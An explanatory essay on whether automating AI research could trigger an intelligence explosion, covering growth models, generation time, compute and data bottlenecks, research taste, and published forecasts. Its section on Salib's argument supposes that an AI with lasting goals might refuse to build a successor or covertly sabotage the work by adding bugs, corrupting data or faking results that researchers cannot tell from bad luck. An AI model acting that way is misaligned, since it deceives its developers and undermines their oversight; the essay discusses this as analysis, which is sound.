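For AI research, A is algorithmic efficiency. If A has risen from 1 to 10, a developer can get the same result with a tenth of the computing power. L is the amount of research labour, dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency grows, and k is a constant.

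The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them repeat each other's work or wait for one another, so λ is lower. With λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7 ≈ 1.6).

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.6, the team's annual percentage gain falls by about a third each time efficiency doubles, because the team has used up the easier ideas. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a population that had also been growing exponentially.

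AI can supply its own labour. Suppose models can do all the research as well as people can, and let C be the computing power available to run them. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so

L = C · A

Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = k · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, C^λ is a constant, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^r, with the growth exponent r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β. Some authors state the same threshold as λ/β > 1, and some of them call that ratio r, so their values of r aren't directly comparable with the growth exponent. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.6, for example, the growth exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.17.

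In the Forethought paper where he doubted that scaffold rewriting could take off, Toby Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, in which the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since they could also work on making themselves smarter. However, the equation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes its estimate too high.

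### Slowing down and running away

Start with A = 1 and k = 1 per year. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.9, then r = 0.8 and the solution is

A(t) = (1 + 0.2t)⁵

The first doubling of efficiency takes 0.74 years, and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. Efficiency never stops growing, but the feedback is too weak to sustain the initial growth rate.

Now lower β to 0.6, so that r = 1.1. The solution becomes

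A(t) = 1 / (1 − 0.1t)¹⁰

The first doubling takes 0.67 years, and each later one is 7% shorter. Doublings that shrink by a constant percentage add up to a finite time, here ten years. At year 10 the formula divides by zero and the model diverges. The borderline case, r = 1, is ordinary exponential growth:

| Efficiency after | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
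| 5 years | 32 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 years | 172 | 8,103 | 10 billion |

After one year the three cases are nearly the same, and noisy data could not tell them apart.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A curve like the one for r = 1.1 can still describe growth well for a while. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that for most of history, the human population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. If that pattern had continued, the population would also have reached infinity at a finite date. Growth slowed in the twentieth century, when birth rates fell.

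### Why the exponent may change

The equation assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. With λ = 0.7, about 19,000 times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast, and adding more would always speed it up further. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

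Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and putting the results back together. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many agents, are an example. If this technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

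AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since copies can start with the same weights and context and share all their records. Trammell thinks this could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But the copies may also be too alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

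In Trammell's model, an estimate that puts the feedback below the threshold still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an estimate above it no longer guarantees one. Someone would also have to measure how fast coordination improves, which almost nobody has tried. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time to see when extra agents mostly duplicate work.

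The feedback can also weaken because AI helps with only part of the job. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two parts cost the same at first, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second part 10 times cheaper makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and making it 100 times cheaper still doesn't quite double efficiency. Progress might accelerate sharply at first and then nearly stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. If a routine already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast.

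### Generation time

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately started producing the next one. But a person or an AI agent has to write the new training code, run it, and start using the resulting model. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the "generation time", and his August 2026 paper shows that it matters more than the earlier models imply.

If improvements take effect only once every six months in the r = 1.1 case, each step adds 0.5 × A^1.1 to A. Growth still accelerates, with the first step multiplying efficiency by 1.5 and the twentieth by about 2.5. But after five years efficiency has reached about 120, compared with 1,024 in the continuous model. At year 10, when the continuous model goes to infinity, efficiency with six-month steps is about 200,000.

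With a fixed generation time, no amount of improvement per turn can produce a true singularity, because only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the generation time shrinks but can't go below some minimum, such as a week.

For capability to reach infinity in finite time, Ord proves, infinitely many turns have to fit into that time, and the gains from them must add up without limit. An early example came from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the doubled researchers need one year for the next, then half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years:

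2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

A singularity requires the generation time to approach zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If successive generations take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, and there is no singularity even if each generation brings an enormous gain. If the generations shorten fast enough, the gains can be modest. A constant gain per generation is sufficient, and so are gains of 1, then ½, then ⅓ and so on.

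Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines, for example, takes decades. AI may shorten such loops a great deal, but each probably has a minimum. He considers the following course plausible, assuming that every turn multiplies capability by about the same factor:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
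2. AI takes over more and more of the work. The generation time falls, so the growth rate rises and progress is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Fully automated research goes on at a steady exponential rate, much higher than the original one.
4. Capability nears a ceiling set by the chips, the algorithms or the training data, and the curve levels off.

The third phase could still be very fast. If each turn adds 10%, one turn a year gives 10% annual growth, one a month gives growth by a factor of about 3 each year, and one a week gives a factor of about 140. Ord himself warns that a constant tenfold speed-up, even without further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year.

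Ord's result counts mainly against an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, where capability reaches infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration remains possible for as long as generation times keep falling or the gains per turn keep growing. The result also makes a strict explosion very hard to recognise in advance. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising at that pace, capability would grow faster than any exponential but still be finite at every date. Whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period can't settle the question, although Ord accepts them as some evidence.

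### Estimating the returns to research

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but growth rates give their ratio. In Jones's equation, efficiency grows at a percentage rate of k · L^λ · A^(−β). If that rate has been roughly steady, the growth in labour must just have made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Then λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, and

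λ/β = g_A / g_L

where g_A and g_L are the two growth rates. If efficiency has grown faster than research effort, the ratio is above one.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared growth in efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers, which they used as their measure of effort. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster. If they are right, the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, without more computing power.

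The margin is thin, though, in the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect. By a widely used estimate, pretraining efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, which gives a ratio between 1.6 and 1.0. But research also uses chips, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If chips count for half of research effort, the ratio drops to between 1.2 and 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues use a growth factor of three for both efficiency and effort, which makes the ratio exactly one.

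A more basic reason for caution is that Jones built his equation for a whole economy, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. After full automation, the AI workforce might grow a thousandfold in a few years, and there is no historical data on how research responds to such rapid growth.

Other feedback loops may also strengthen the software loop. AI can improve chip designs and earn money to pay for more chips and research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and find that growth becomes explosive if the loops' combined strength outweighs diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result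 if AI takes over tasks fast enough, but that is a doubtful assumption. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop alone about a 50% chance of being strong enough to sustain acceleration, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips.

Feedback loops that involve factories are stronger but slower, and part of their effect comes from faster growth in computing power. An explosion that depended on them would therefore not count as self-sustaining acceleration, though the result might look much the same.

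### How strong the loop is now

The condition λ/β > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Today people still do an important part of it, and a gain in efficiency does not add the same percentage to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by two further terms:

(λ/β) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If research were fully automated and L = C · A held, the product of the last two terms would be one, and the condition would reduce to the earlier one.

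To put numbers in, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among existing models, ten times the training compute has gone with a rise of about 15 points. Since ECI works like a logarithm, they define capability as e^ECI, which makes its response to compute about 6.5. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. With λ/β = 1, the condition becomes

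response of research effort to capability > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

One more point of ECI therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the new model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that response properly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Spread over those 16 points, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff later reported comes to about 9% per point:

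ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

That is well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have taken a speed-up of about twelvefold over the same 16 points. Cotra noted that some Anthropic staff have since informally reported speed-ups of roughly that size. But they were describing internal models, which presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, and their own speed, which is only one part of what research needs.

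The threshold itself is uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary a great deal, partly because some cover only pretraining and others the whole of development. This table applies four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with research effort still tripling each year:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | λ/β | Extra research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
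| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency gains have not sped up to match, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.

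Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but they expect it to get stronger. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average over the past two years probably understates how much the next point of ECI will help them.

### Naam's estimate and the choice of axes

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress extremely rapidly compared with almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

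Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who calculate that a fourfold speed-up gives the loop a little over half the strength it needs. If the loop were instead 5 to 10 times too weak, with everything else unchanged, research effort would have grown only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the same 16 points. That is plausible, because people tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. The two estimates are compatible if most of the reported fourfold gain did not turn into research progress.

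Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of AI progress accelerating. That claim looks weaker since METR's assessment of Anthropic, whatever caused the speed-up there. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that even the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, accept that progress has accelerated. They object that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But if ideas are getting harder to find, that only means β is above zero, which nearly everyone in the debate assumes. To rule out self-sustaining acceleration under full automation, β has to be larger than λ.

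Naam similarly argues that returns are diminishing sharply and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Whether returns look diminishing depends on the scale used to measure capability. On the ECI scale, each further 15 points takes ten times as much compute. On the e^ECI scale, the same models' capability rises about 90-fold each time compute doubles, and neither scale is the true one. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their ratings have risen in a roughly straight line for decades, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

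The choice of capability scale affects METR's ratio, but not Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, provided that estimate comes from the full product. If a new scale makes capability respond ten times less to efficiency, it also makes research effort respond ten times more to capability, so the product stays the same. Disputing Naam's estimate therefore means disputing the data behind it, above all the figure for how much AI has sped up research so far.

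A more serious difficulty is that the number applies to a loop in which people still make many of the decisions. Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, and the loop's present strength is a poor guide to that. Each research task that models take over moves the last two terms of the condition closer to their values under full automation. The outcome would then depend on whether λ/β is greater than one, and current estimates fall on both sides. Someone who thinks acceleration very unlikely even under full automation has to argue that λ is smaller than β, that λ will fall as the number of AI researchers grows, or that some other input will run short.

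## Bottlenecks in compute, time, data, judgement and motive

The condition λ > β assumes that AI researchers need only chips to run on, but they also need chips for experiments, time for training runs, data, and a way of choosing what to try. How much a shortage of one of these slows progress depends on how well more of something else can make up for it.

### How far labour can replace experiments

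Economists measure how easily computing power and labour can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per worker. At σ = 0, the two inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra computing power to run experiments.

The standard formula for research output is

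F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of computing power. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

F = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. With K held there, ten times the labour raises output to 1.8, and unlimited labour only doubles it. At σ = 1 the formula turns into Cobb–Douglas, the version Cotra used, and ten times the labour gives √10, or 3.2 times the output:

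| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below one, but the ceiling can be very high. With equal weights it is 2 at σ = 0.5, 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. Showing that σ is slightly below one would rule out endless acceleration on fixed chips, but not an enormous burst.

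Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation. In the notation of the last section, growth on fixed chips becomes explosive under these conditions:

| Elasticity | Condition |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ = 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.6, efficiency went to infinity in ten years. It still does if σ is above one. Under Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) with equal weights, the 0.7 is halved to 0.35, which is less than 0.6, so growth slows down. If σ is below one, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

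### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from a total of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. The more the companies shifted towards computing power in response, the higher σ must be.

With research compute as the input, the estimate was σ = 2.58, so labour could replace computing power quite easily. But a bigger frontier model may need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that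 labour cannot replace experiments at all.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input the second version is about. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same over the decade, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

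Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They would like companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

The best reply to the compute objection is that good researchers get more out of each experiment. If results from runs a thousandth of the full size carry over to large models, the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. But a fixed advantage like this raises the limit on progress only once. To keep raising it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. The weak-to-strong project is a reason for caution, because the one method the researchers tried on a production model brought no clear gain.

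### Training runs and chip production

A frontier training run can take months, and faster thinking doesn't shorten it. If each new model took three months of research and three of training, AI that made the research instantaneous would only double the pace, because training would still take three months. Training time also sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time.

Companies can partly work around the length of training runs. They can use a threefold gain in efficiency to train the same model in one month instead of a better model in three, though they can't get the full benefit of both. They can also keep training an existing model with reinforcement learning. The length of a full run therefore limits how often companies can produce new base models more than how often their best models improve.

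Adding chips takes even longer, because it requires more factories, power stations and grid connections. Anthropic names chip fabrication and grid expansion among the things that could stall AI progress, though it thinks a stall is unlikely. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

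Self-sustaining acceleration is by definition acceleration without faster growth in computing power, so slow chip production does not rule it out directly. It matters if experiments are hard to replace, or if better algorithms need bigger training runs to pay off. There is evidence for the latter. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Their appendix gives an extreme version:

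C = min(A, T) · T

With training compute (T) fixed at 10, raising the quality of the algorithms (A) from 1 to 10 raises capability (C) from 10 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 does not increase capability any further.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same evidence. Companies expected to have many more chips each year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well on larger runs. A company that could not get more chips would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms, and might find them.

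### Skills without records, tasks without a verifier

Much skilled work leaves no text to learn from. A researcher may learn over hundreds of runs to suspect a corrupted data file from the shape of a training curve, but published papers mostly describe the runs that worked. People pick up such skills on the job, whereas a model with fixed weights keeps only what is in its context and any notes its scaffold saves.

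In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called this lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that developers would not solve within the next few years. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Developers still do not normally change a model's weights after training, so Douglas seems to have predicted a solution too soon.

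Missing records may limit AI research less than they limit most work. When agents run the experiments, they log every command, failed run and human correction, and a company can train its next model on those logs, whereas no comparable record exists of how a good nurse or plumber works.

The supply of data could still limit recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues quote one researcher's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". They think better filtering of web text is a one-time gain. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are more promising, since AI systems could help build them, but each kind of task needs a verifier.

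Even within AI research, some results take much less time and compute to verify than others. An agent can check in minutes whether a routine runs faster, while a new architecture may need a large training run to show whether it is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up the optimisation of existing systems more than the design of new ones. The feedback loop could then accelerate progress on narrow skills, such as coding and mathematics, while progress in messier work stays slow. They allow that gains in narrow skills could also help with messier work. For example, a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use.

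### Research taste

Even when agents can write and run almost any experiment, someone still has to decide which ones to run on a limited supply of chips. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments, and one idea in fifty works. If it picks ideas at random, it can expect two successes. If it has a researcher whose picks work one time in ten, it can expect ten. To match that by picking at random, it would need five times the computing power. A shortage of chips therefore limits progress more when experiments are poorly chosen.

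This is the case for treating taste as the scarce input. Anthropic accepts that people still have the advantage in taste and judgement, but replies that AI research rarely depends on a flash of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, "most progress is incremental". Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work.

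Anthropic adds that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each person could steer far more work, but this is true only up to a point. If choosing directions takes 5% of the total effort and everything else comes to take no time, research gets 20 times faster and then stops speeding up, unless people also get faster at choosing. A 20-fold speed-up would change the world a great deal, but it would not be self-sustaining. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it.

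For the acceleration to continue, models would also have to take over choosing which research to pursue. Anthropic suggests that models may lack taste only for a while, as they once lacked the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Its models' rising scores at suggesting the next step in a research session fit that view. Taste can also be partly checked, because every finished experiment shows whether it was a good choice, and a company that has recorded thousands of small experiments has thousands of such examples. It has far fewer examples of decisions that open up a new line of research, and those take years to judge.

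### Friction that grows with complexity

Nathan Lambert doubts that models will acquire this judgement soon. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he accepts that the gains from AI are real but expects the losses to grow as companies add more agents and chips, because leading models are extremely complicated and getting more so. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

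While he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, many people expected AutoML, software that searches for better network designs and settings, to transform the field, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do much more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers any time soon.

Lambert also expects a company to get little from its ten-thousandth agent. Copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions, and they wait for the same few people. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, from computer architecture:

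speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of workers. If p is 95%, four agents make the work 3.5 times as fast, 40 agents 14 times and 400 agents 19 times, so the last 360 agents add less speed than the 36 before them. Lambert makes the same point about researchers. Many can find work for three or four agents, but few could think up 300 tasks every morning. Agents can also write tasks for other agents, which raises p, but he thinks the models will soon run into the same difficulty.

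His last source of friction is office politics. The improvements that agents make today come from experiments costing less than a million dollars a day, but he thinks a company is unlikely to let AI models spend billions without people arguing over who gets the chips.

Lambert supports the general claim that complexity slows progress with the "complexity brake", an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and a study which found that patents per head peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor guide to AI research, where progress has been fast for over a decade even as the systems became far more complex. The more specific frictions are better supported. Cunningham and colleagues likewise say that agents may soon get diminishing returns from optimising algorithms, and they list this among the best evidence against acceleration.

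METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is only weak evidence against Lambert's forecast of nearly linear progress, because he also predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step. His forecast would be wrong if the pace keeps rising after companies have automated the easier engineering.

### Language models as the wrong kind of system

Lambert worries that agents that are good at small improvements won't produce the new paradigms that some abilities may require. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes the stronger claim that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever training or scaffolding people add. He also believes that a different kind of AI will become superintelligent, and very suddenly.

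Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a better learning algorithm exists. Its design fits into a fairly small genome and evolved on the savannah, yet people with that same design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing knowledge but leaves them no clear way past it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but a language model trained on text without grammar would not.

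Byrnes expects the new kind of system to need about as much hardware as one gaming computer, even for training. From its first impressive results to superintelligence he allows at most about 30 person-years of research and two years on the calendar. He explains the difference from the usual forecast with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

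Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect an explosion from language models think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI researchers will increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will drop when the paradigm changes. Intelligence could then take off without recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement would only shorten an already short process. Someone can therefore consistently think that recursive self-improvement in language models is very unlikely and that an intelligence explosion is likely.

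Byrnes acknowledges that he doesn't defend his main premise in the essay, and his hardware estimate depends on his own theory of what the brain computes. The claim that imitation limits what language models can achieve also looks weaker in mathematics, where AI has since helped to solve open problems. But proofs have a perfect verifier, so this doesn't show that language models can exceed that limit in every field.

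Others share his doubt that scaling is enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun's view that scaling language models alone won't lead to human-level AI, and counts Sutskever among the doubters. It also notes little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

A new paradigm, if one is needed, may not take long to arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks leading to today's models, including deep learning around 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. If the missing idea is about as big as one of these, it could be a few years away. A reader's comment on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes its prediction of a sudden change, arguing that developers could make the change more gradual by combining the new algorithm with imitation and existing language models.

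Language models might also help to find the new paradigm. Byrnes expects them to help about as much as a programming library or a search engine does, but that now looks like an underestimate, because agents already carry out much of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. If language models found the new paradigm and used it to build a successor that wasn't a language model, that would still count as recursive self-improvement.

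### Whether an AI would choose to build its successor

An AI able to improve itself might have reasons not to. Peter Salib, a law professor, draws this conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) from the standard argument that advanced AI is dangerous to people. On that argument, a highly capable system can have almost any goal, nearly every goal gives it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and nobody knows how to make sure that it has the right one. Salib points out that an AI would face the same danger from a more capable successor. He writes of AI "fearing" this, but means only that a system that acts to achieve its goals would behave as if it were afraid.

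His example is an AI that people train to make paper clips. Training rewards it for bending metal, so it comes to value bending for its own sake. It then considers training a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster, come to value casting, and take all the metal, which would be a disaster by the first AI's goals. Using the same reward doesn't prevent this, because the reward doesn't determine which goals a system learns. The AI also can't copy its goals directly, because they are spread across weights that nobody, including the AI, can interpret.

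Whether an AI would stop for this reason depends on the order in which it gains three abilities. Salib expects it to understand the danger first, then become able to improve AI, and only later learn how to pass its goals on to a successor. He notes that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and no one has worked out how to give an AI the goals they intend. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, if the AIs get to decide.

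Today's language models work on their successors because people tell them to. Salib's argument excludes tools that have no awareness of their own goals, and he accepts that people might push ahead anyway. But current models are hard to classify as such tools. Salib reports that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI should be wary of a more capable one. Its successors can give the same explanation and then keep working on the training code.

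A model can describe the danger of a successor with different goals without having a goal of its own that the successor would threaten. If its strongest tendency is to finish the task it has been given, building such a successor doesn't conflict with that tendency. Companies also choose which models to keep, and they would probably retrain or replace one that refused to work on its successor.

The argument is stronger for a system with lasting goals and the freedom to act on them. Such a system might prefer improvements that don't change its weights, such as a better scaffold or faster hardware. Salib considers faster hardware a relatively low-risk route, though he thinks even this could change an AI's goals. If people ordered such a system to build a successor anyway, it could add bugs to the code, corrupt the data or produce false results that lead researchers into dead ends. The developers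 would see a run of failed experiments and might find it hard to tell sabotage from bad luck.

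## The probabilities researchers have published

Few of the people who argue about these bottlenecks have published a probability, and those who have mostly chose different events. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that many people in AI safety make together: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. A forecaster can accept the first prediction and still doubt the other two.

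### What each forecast is about

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the probability of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at over 60%. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) defines this as an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He gives a lower probability, 30%, for 2027 because he thinks research needs some creativity that models haven't yet shown in a major way. His forecast is about what AI could do, so it could come true even if companies kept people in charge.

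The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two more demanding milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think SAR will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

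In a pilot study from August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked about pace, questioning eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or three times as fast. Growth could meet this threshold without accelerating further after the rate tripled. Extra chips could also contribute, though both groups thought much faster growth in physical computing power unlikely.

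Other estimates concern what happens after AI reaches a certain level. Forethought gives about a 50% chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration once AI research is automated. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the time between human-level AI and a system that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. The post gives a 25% chance that this gap is under two years, 50% under ten and 75% under fifty.

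Surveys of AI researchers have also asked about an intelligence explosion. In the largest such survey at the time, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, asked some respondents to judge the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technology advance far faster within five years. A majority gave this argument about an even chance or better of being broadly right, as majorities had since 2016.

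They could give that answer without expecting an explosion soon, because the argument assumes that AI already does nearly all the research. The same survey's combined forecast gave even odds that AI could do every human job by 2116. The survey a year earlier had put that date at 2164, and a 48-year shift in one year suggests that such distant dates were never very firm.

This table collects the main numbers and matches each event to the closest of the five claims set out at the beginning:

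| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | End of 2027 | 30% | One round of gain, without people |
| Clark, May 2026 | The same | End of 2028 | Over 60% | One round of gain, without people |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | End of 2027 | "Likely" | Improvement of the improver |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Improvement of the improver |
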